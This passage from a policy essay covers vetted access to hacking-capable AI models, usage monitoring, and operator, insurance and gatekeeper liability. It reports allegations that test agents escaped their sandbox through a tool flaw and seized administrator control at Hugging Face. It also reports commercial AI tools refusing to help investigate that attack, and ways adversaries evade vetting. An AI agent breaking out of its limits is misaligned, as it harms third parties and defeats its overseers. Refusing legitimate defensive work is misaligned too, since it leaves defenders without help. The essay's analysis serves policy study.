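A photo ID requirement probably deters some casual adversaries, because they would have to attach their own name to a crime. Someone who wants to get into a former partner's accounts, for example, may not know how to set up an open model or find a reseller. But this protection is weakening as hacking tools get easier to use. Moving to an open model can also save money. On tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 would cost $15.17 per task at list prices, while the open model GLM-5.2 would cost $6.12.

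Commercial adversaries can treat the checks as a small business expense. In Squire's experiment, the conversation cost about 2.5 cents for each payment of at least $35. An illicit reseller charging twice the normal price would add another 2.5 cents per payment. A check hurts this kind of adversary only if it blocks access to an ability that no cheaper model has, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Vetted access does that for a few months, unless the adversary gets an approved account.

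A state has more ways around the checks. It can create a convincing security company, recruit someone at an approved one or run a model on its own computers. Some states can also get models from domestic AI companies. Vetting won't stop a state from using a model six months older than the best one, but it should slow a state that wants the best, and may force it to risk exposing a recruit or a front company.

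### What honest users pay

Defenders who aren't vetted get worse tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards were stricter than ideal, although they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A security researcher, however, triggers them far more often than a novelist does.

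Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, however skilled they are. A one-person testing firm can't meet the requirement for two certified testers, so it needs an accreditation or a public credit in its own name. A large company can usually use a security certificate it already has. The ring's invented company might qualify more easily than an honest one-person firm, because the ring can choose its paperwork to fit the rules.

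Documents are another obstacle. Anthropic accepts physical government photo IDs from "most countries", so people from the other countries cannot verify their identity. It says it does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs, so a refugee with only a temporary certificate would fail, as would somebody waiting for a replacement card. A professional criminal, however, can buy a real document or pay its owner to take the selfie.

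Organizations that pass an identity check can still be denied access because of their location. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says access returned for "a set of US organizations" once the government approved. A foreign hospital or power company may have to defend itself without the model against attackers who face no such restriction.

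The programmes also give AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organizations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. A firm with access may find flaws that its competitors can't. One of OpenAI's criteria is how much an applicant can strengthen the wider security community, which seems likely to favour well-known firms. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but this doesn't replace an independent appeal.

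### Monitoring use instead of checking names

A provider can learn things from an account's behaviour that it couldn't learn from an identity check. The state-sponsored group could call itself a security company, but it still had to ask the model for help breaking into other organizations. A hijacked account may start making kinds of requests its owner never made. A reseller's account may carry requests from dozens of unrelated people.

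Closing accounts quickly also makes each exchange more expensive. At $1 per account, the 24,000 accounts in the Claude copying campaign would have cost $24,000. If Anthropic had closed each account after 20 exchanges, collecting 16 million exchanges would have taken 800,000 accounts and cost $800,000. An AI company might still be able to afford that, but it would be hard to organize. But for a criminal who needs only a thousand exchanges to break into a rich company, the cost would rise to just $50.

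Monitoring can fail to distinguish an authorized security test from a real attack because the two can look identical. Identity checks help in these cases. Suppose 1,000 accounts ask for a working exploit, 950 of them belonging to honest testers and 50 to attackers. If 855 of the testers and two of the attackers have passed vetting, only 0.2% of the vetted accounts are malicious, compared with 34% of the others. The provider can then help vetted accounts and refuse the rest, though it would turn away 95 honest testers.

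I think this supports requiring identity checks for a few dangerous abilities and monitoring use for everything else. Anthropic roughly follows this pattern. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes the company as saying that identity checks on Claude apply to a "small number of cases". Vetted users still face some restrictions. OpenAI, for example, blocks them from activities such as stealing passwords and deploying malware.

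Providers cannot monitor every use of their models equally well. OpenAI warns that it can see less of what customers do when they use its models through another company's platform or under agreements not to store data, so it may limit access to its more permissive models in those cases. No provider can monitor an open-weight model running on a private computer, so tighter monitoring may push careful adversaries towards open-weight models.

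Monitoring for malicious agents also reduces legitimate customers' privacy. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. It promises not to train Claude on this data, to log all employee access to it, and to delete it afterwards in almost all cases. Keeping the data lets the company spot attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless. But a law firm or newspaper may not want its confidential work stored on another company's servers at all. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns customers that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now closely linked.

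Anthropic is developing a way to run automated safety checks on data that stays in the customer's own systems. Some customers of the verification programme can already avoid having their data stored at all. These options should help large organizations keep more of their data private, but a freelance journalist is unlikely to have suitable systems.

Identity checks create a second store of sensitive data. Persona, which checks documents for Anthropic, holds the photo IDs and selfies. It also provides age checks for ChatGPT and the game platform Roblox. A leak from Persona could expose honest users, as the leak of Indonesian SIM records did.

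## Whom does operator liability deter?

Operator liability mainly deters people and companies that victims can find and that have money to lose. It can make them more careful with their AI agents, but it does little to stop a fraud ring, whose victims could already sue if they knew where it was. Compulsory insurance, bonds and lawsuits against gatekeepers could fill part of this gap, but would place some burden on honest operators.

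### How liability makes an operator careful

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent could make a mistake that costs other people $1,000,000. The firm can choose between four levels of precaution.

| Precautions | Cost per year | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Spending limits | $3,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $13,000 |
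| Limits and human approval | $8,000 | 0.2% | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Limits and two human approvals | $12,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $13,000 |

Human approval is worth adding to the spending limits because it costs another $5,000 and avoids another $8,000 of expected harm. A second approval would cost $4,000 and avoid only $1,000 of harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls the level of care with the lowest total cost "efficient", which here means spending limits and one approval.

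Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm its agent causes, however careful the firm was. It bears the total in the last column, so it picks the row with the lowest total. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires limits and one approval, the firm spends $8,000 on them and owes nothing if an accident still happens.

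Both rules lead to the same precautions here, but under negligence the victims bear the remaining $2,000 of expected harm, which can affect whether the firm uses the agent at all. If the agent is worth $9,000 a year to the firm, the firm will run it under negligence but not under strict liability. Strict liability gives the better result in this case because the agent costs the firm and the victims $10,000 in total. Under strict liability, the court also doesn't have to decide which precautions a careful operator would take, which is hard when the technology is new.

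### Too little money, no name or a foreign address

A hobbyist who owns $10,000 might run the same agent. Victims could collect at most $10,000 of the $1,000,000 harm, so without precautions the hobbyist expects to pay 2% of $10,000, or $200 a year. Even spending limits cost $3,000, so the hobbyist does without them. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. It also leads people to run agents that nobody should run. An agent that earns $500 and causes $20,000 of expected harm each year still looks profitable to the hobbyist.

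Negligence can work better than strict liability for operators who could pay for much of the harm but not all of it. Under strict liability, an operator with $600,000 would expect to spend a total of $9,000 with limits alone and $9,200 with human approval added, so it would skip the approval. Under negligence, adding approval would remove all liability and bring the total to $8,000, so the operator would add it. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that such comparisons depend on whether care costs money or only effort, but in this example the operator's choices are the same either way.

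A rich operator can also choose to be judgment-proof by putting the agent in a company that owns almost nothing. Hadfield and colleagues worry that legal personhood for agents could make this easier by letting people shift liability onto the agent.

Some operators have money but stay hidden. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes these "disappearing" defendants from judgment-proof ones, whom earlier writers had often grouped with them. If victims would identify a millionaire operator after only one accident in 100, a millionaire taking no precautions expects to pay $200 a year, the same as the hobbyist. But the remedies differ. Insurance can cover damages that a poor operator can't pay, but it doesn't help victims who don't know whom to sue. Larger damages can make up for a low chance of being caught, but only if the operator can pay them.

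Even if an operator abroad is rich and well known, a victim who wins in court at home may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment, which is rarely worthwhile for a $5,000 loss. Collecting the money is easier if the operator has a bank account or paying customers in the victim's country, because a court there can seize the account or the customers' payments.

The fraud ring is often hidden, abroad and short of seizable assets all at once. If victims successfully sued over one campaign in 2,000 and recovered the full $2,000 it took in, the ring would lose an average of $1 per campaign. A new law on operator liability wouldn't add to that cost, since fraud victims can already sue. States also have little to fear from such a law. It might deter some casual adversaries, such as a man who uses an agent to attack a former partner's accounts. The former partner may well guess who did it, and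 he may have a job and savings to lose.

This pattern is much less of a problem for accidents. Businesses that run agents openly usually have assets and an address, and they know better than a legislature which precautions would work. A liability rule lets them choose the cheapest ones.

### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is close to an ideal case for operator liability, because OpenAI had both developed the agents and set them running, and it can afford to pay damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarizes the account in a complaint by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit:

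1. OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to have no internet access except through an internal copy of a software tool.
2. The agents exploited a flaw in the tool and had reached the internet by 26 May.
3. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later.
4. On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face. In under 13 hours they gained administrator control over several groups of its computers.

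These are allegations, although they draw heavily on OpenAI's own technical report and on one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If they are accurate, OpenAI had a warning several days before the breach and could have kept the tests paused. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), some security researchers blame a test environment that OpenAI may not have isolated properly. A company should work harder to avoid this kind of mistake if it has to pay for the consequences.

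The law faces a similar problem when employees cause harm. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) explains that making the employer pay is most useful when the employee can't pay and the employer can, especially if the employer can also supervise the work. An AI agent normally has no money, so the argument for making its operator pay is even stronger. Employer liability also saves the victim from having to work out which employee was at fault. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the breach, and operator liability would spare Hugging Face from having to work out what each of them did.

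But Hugging Face hasn't sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for work on security. LASST filed its own suit on 29 September. It had to show that the breach had harmed LASST itself, so it cited dozens of hours its staff had spent briefing regulators and the public. It wants a court order against further unauthorized access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

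California's attorney general followed with a suit on 16 November, accusing OpenAI of testing dangerous technology without enough safeguards. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Both suits are too recent to show how much a breach like this will cost the operator. But if the most obvious victim doesn't sue, even a rich and easily identified company may expect to pay much less than the cost of the harm it causes.

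### What AB 316 changes

LASST relies on AB 316, a Californian law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), despite opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group.

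Victims still have to prove their case under AB 316, which doesn't introduce strict liability. In an ordinary accident, they have to show that the operator was careless. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. For example, if a travel firm's agent books fifty rooms that nobody wanted, the firm can't simply blame the agent, but it can argue that the model's provider sold it a faulty product.

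Proving what a company knew may be harder. The hacking law that LASST invokes covers people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". AB 316 stops OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence, but it doesn't attribute an agent's knowledge to the company.

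The law will probably make solvent operators somewhat more careful, because it removes a defence they might have relied on. It changes nothing for fraud rings, which don't appear in court and so have no use for a defence.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

Many US states make drivers buy liability insurance, partly because many couldn't pay for a serious accident. A similar rule for agents would give the hobbyist a reason to take care. If the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected harm, $1,000,000 of cover costs $20,000 a year without precautions and $2,000 with limits and human approval, so spending $8,000 on those precautions saves $18,000 in premiums.

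Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful its customers are. If it has to charge everyone the same premium, precautions no longer save the customer money. The operator with $600,000, who would have set spending limits under strict liability, might then drop them because the insurer pays for any accident. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can reduce precautions in this way.

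Insurers may find it hard to judge the risk of AI agents. Kolt reports that fewer than 20% of the developers behind 67 agents in an early index disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported outside safety evaluations. An insurer could ask for more information than developers publish, or make human approval a condition of cover, but it would still have few past accidents to base a price on.

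Compulsory insurance can also exclude people who should be allowed to run agents. The careful hobbyist would need $8,000 for precautions and $2,000 for the premium, which together are everything they own. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005) shows that, for this reason, requiring cover for less than the full possible harm can be better.

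A fraud ring won't buy insurance unless somebody refuses to deal with uninsured agents. Even if it buys a policy, its victims may get nothing, because courts can treat a policy as void if it insures someone against the consequences of their own deliberate wrongdoing. An insurer that doesn't have to pay for fraud also has little reason to check whether its customer is a fraudster.

A bond could do more to deter the ring. A bond is money that an operator deposits, or that a guarantor promises to pay, and that the authorities can take if the operator causes harm. Suppose that phone carriers accept only agents with a $10,000 bond, and that the authorities seize the ring's bond after every second campaign. The ring loses an average of $5,000 per campaign, far more than the $1,500 it earns. An honest firm that borrows the $10,000 at 8% interest pays $800 a year and eventually gets the deposit back.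 The bond would no longer deter the ring if the authorities seized it after fewer than 15% of campaigns. How quickly they can seize it also matters, as it does with the letters of credit suggested for phone carriers.

A $10,000 bond would cover only 1% of a $1,000,000 accident, but requiring a $1,000,000 bond would exclude almost every small operator. Shavell makes a similar point about a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring millions in assets would keep out owners who could easily afford the expected harm.

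### When to hold a gatekeeper liable

When the wrongdoer can't pay or stays hidden, the law can hold a gatekeeper liable instead. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examines when it should. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions, which in plainer words are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
2. Gatekeepers don't already have enough reason of their own to prevent it.
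3. They can and will prevent it reliably, even though the wrongdoer may look for another supplier.
4. The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also weighs the burden on innocent people who use the same gatekeeper. Organized fraud meets the first condition, since fraud rings have little to fear from lawsuits or from fines like those US authorities imposed on robocallers and never collected. An accident at a company like OpenAI doesn't meet it, because the victims can sue the company directly. The other three conditions depend on the gatekeeper.

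| Gatekeeper | Existing reason to prevent fraud | Can the ring go elsewhere? | Can it detect fraud cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Some: its reputation suffers, but it earns money from use | Easily, to an open-weight model | Often, because it receives every request |
| Cloud company | Little: it gets paid whatever the software does | Usually, to a foreign company or its own computer | Rarely, because it can't normally see what the software does |
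| Payment network | Some: banks cover refunds on cards, but victims often bear the loss on transfers | With difficulty, unless victims will pay in cryptocurrency | Fairly often, through complaints and test purchases |
| Agent marketplace | Some: bad agents put customers off | Easily, if it can build an agent itself | Partly: it can test an agent before listing it but may not see how buyers use it |

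Payment networks come closest to meeting all of these conditions. Sellers of counterfeit software, for example, lost their bank accounts. Cloud companies are poor candidates because they would have to inspect customers' software to notice a scam, and honest customers would object.

An agent marketplace, where developers offer ready-made agents, could stop casual adversaries who can't build their own agents by refusing to list any that hide their identity or break into accounts. It would be much less useful against a ring with a programmer who could build one.

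Model providers already face lawsuits of this kind. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped her former boyfriend produce fake clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). British Columbia has also sued the company, alleging that it could have prevented a school shooting by telling the police how the shooter had used ChatGPT.

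Both suits concern a casual adversary, who probably wouldn't have set up an open-weight model. If the plaintiffs win, providers will have more reason to act on signs that a user intends to hurt someone. They may also report more harmless people to the police.

### Lawful users and small providers

A gatekeeper that has to pay for its customers' crimes may turn away honest customers too. Suppose a provider earns $50 from each of 1,000 customers, and ten of them each defraud people of $10,000. If the provider must pay the full $100,000, it loses $50,000 and will want to refuse the whole group. If the service is worth $300 more to each honest customer than it costs, refusing everyone destroys $297,000 of value to prevent $100,000 of harm. The provider could raise its price instead, but a competitor that isn't liable could then undercut it.

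CDT, a US digital rights group that wants to limit such liability, argues that this liability leads companies to block legal content and discourages innovation (CDT 2012). The Hugging Face breach is a recent example of how AI companies' caution can obstruct lawful work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from a crime. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Providers would probably refuse more of this work if they feared paying for every misuse.

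A negligence rule would reduce the problem. If a $5 check on each customer were enough to protect the provider from liability, the provider would keep most of its profit and continue to serve the group. But the legislature would have to choose an effective check, or providers would complete it and still let the ring in.

The rule also has to avoid punishing companies that look for misuse. In the 1990s, a US court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it screened users' posts. This exposed Prodigy to more liability than CompuServe, which the court believed didn't screen. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision. An AI company might likewise prefer not to monitor its customers if the records would help people sue it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a possible solution, in which gatekeepers must report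 suspicious clients early and gain immunity if they do so and continue to act in good faith.

A single $1,000,000 judgment could bankrupt a small provider, and some would close or sell to a larger company to avoid the risk. Others might carry on as carelessly as before, because a provider that owns $10,000 is as judgment-proof as the hobbyist. The ring would look for these careless providers. Requiring small providers to carry insurance would make them more responsible but drive more of them out of business. The large companies that remain would then decide who may use agents, and *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed enforcement duties give firms unaccountable power over others.

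### When there is no gatekeeper

Gatekeeper liability is much less effective when people can do without the gatekeeper. Zittrain describes this happening with file-sharing. The US Supreme Court ruled against the software company Grokster in 2005, but people kept distributing and using the same kind of software. Newer versions often had no central service that a court could shut down.

Open-weight models create the same difficulty. Zittrain expected frustrated regulators to turn to software developers and demand that they keep the power to recall or change their software. AB 316 already covers AI developers, so a victim could try to sue the company that released the model. But the company cannot recall or change an open-weight model after releasing it, and if the company is abroad, a US court may struggle to make it pay.

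Making these developers liable would also hurt defenders. If developers had stopped releasing open-weight models for fear of lawsuits, Hugging Face might have had no capable model that would examine the attack. The ring could still have used the models it had already downloaded.

The ring would still need a way to receive its victims' money, so holding careless banks liable would have some effect even if every adversary switched to open-weight models.
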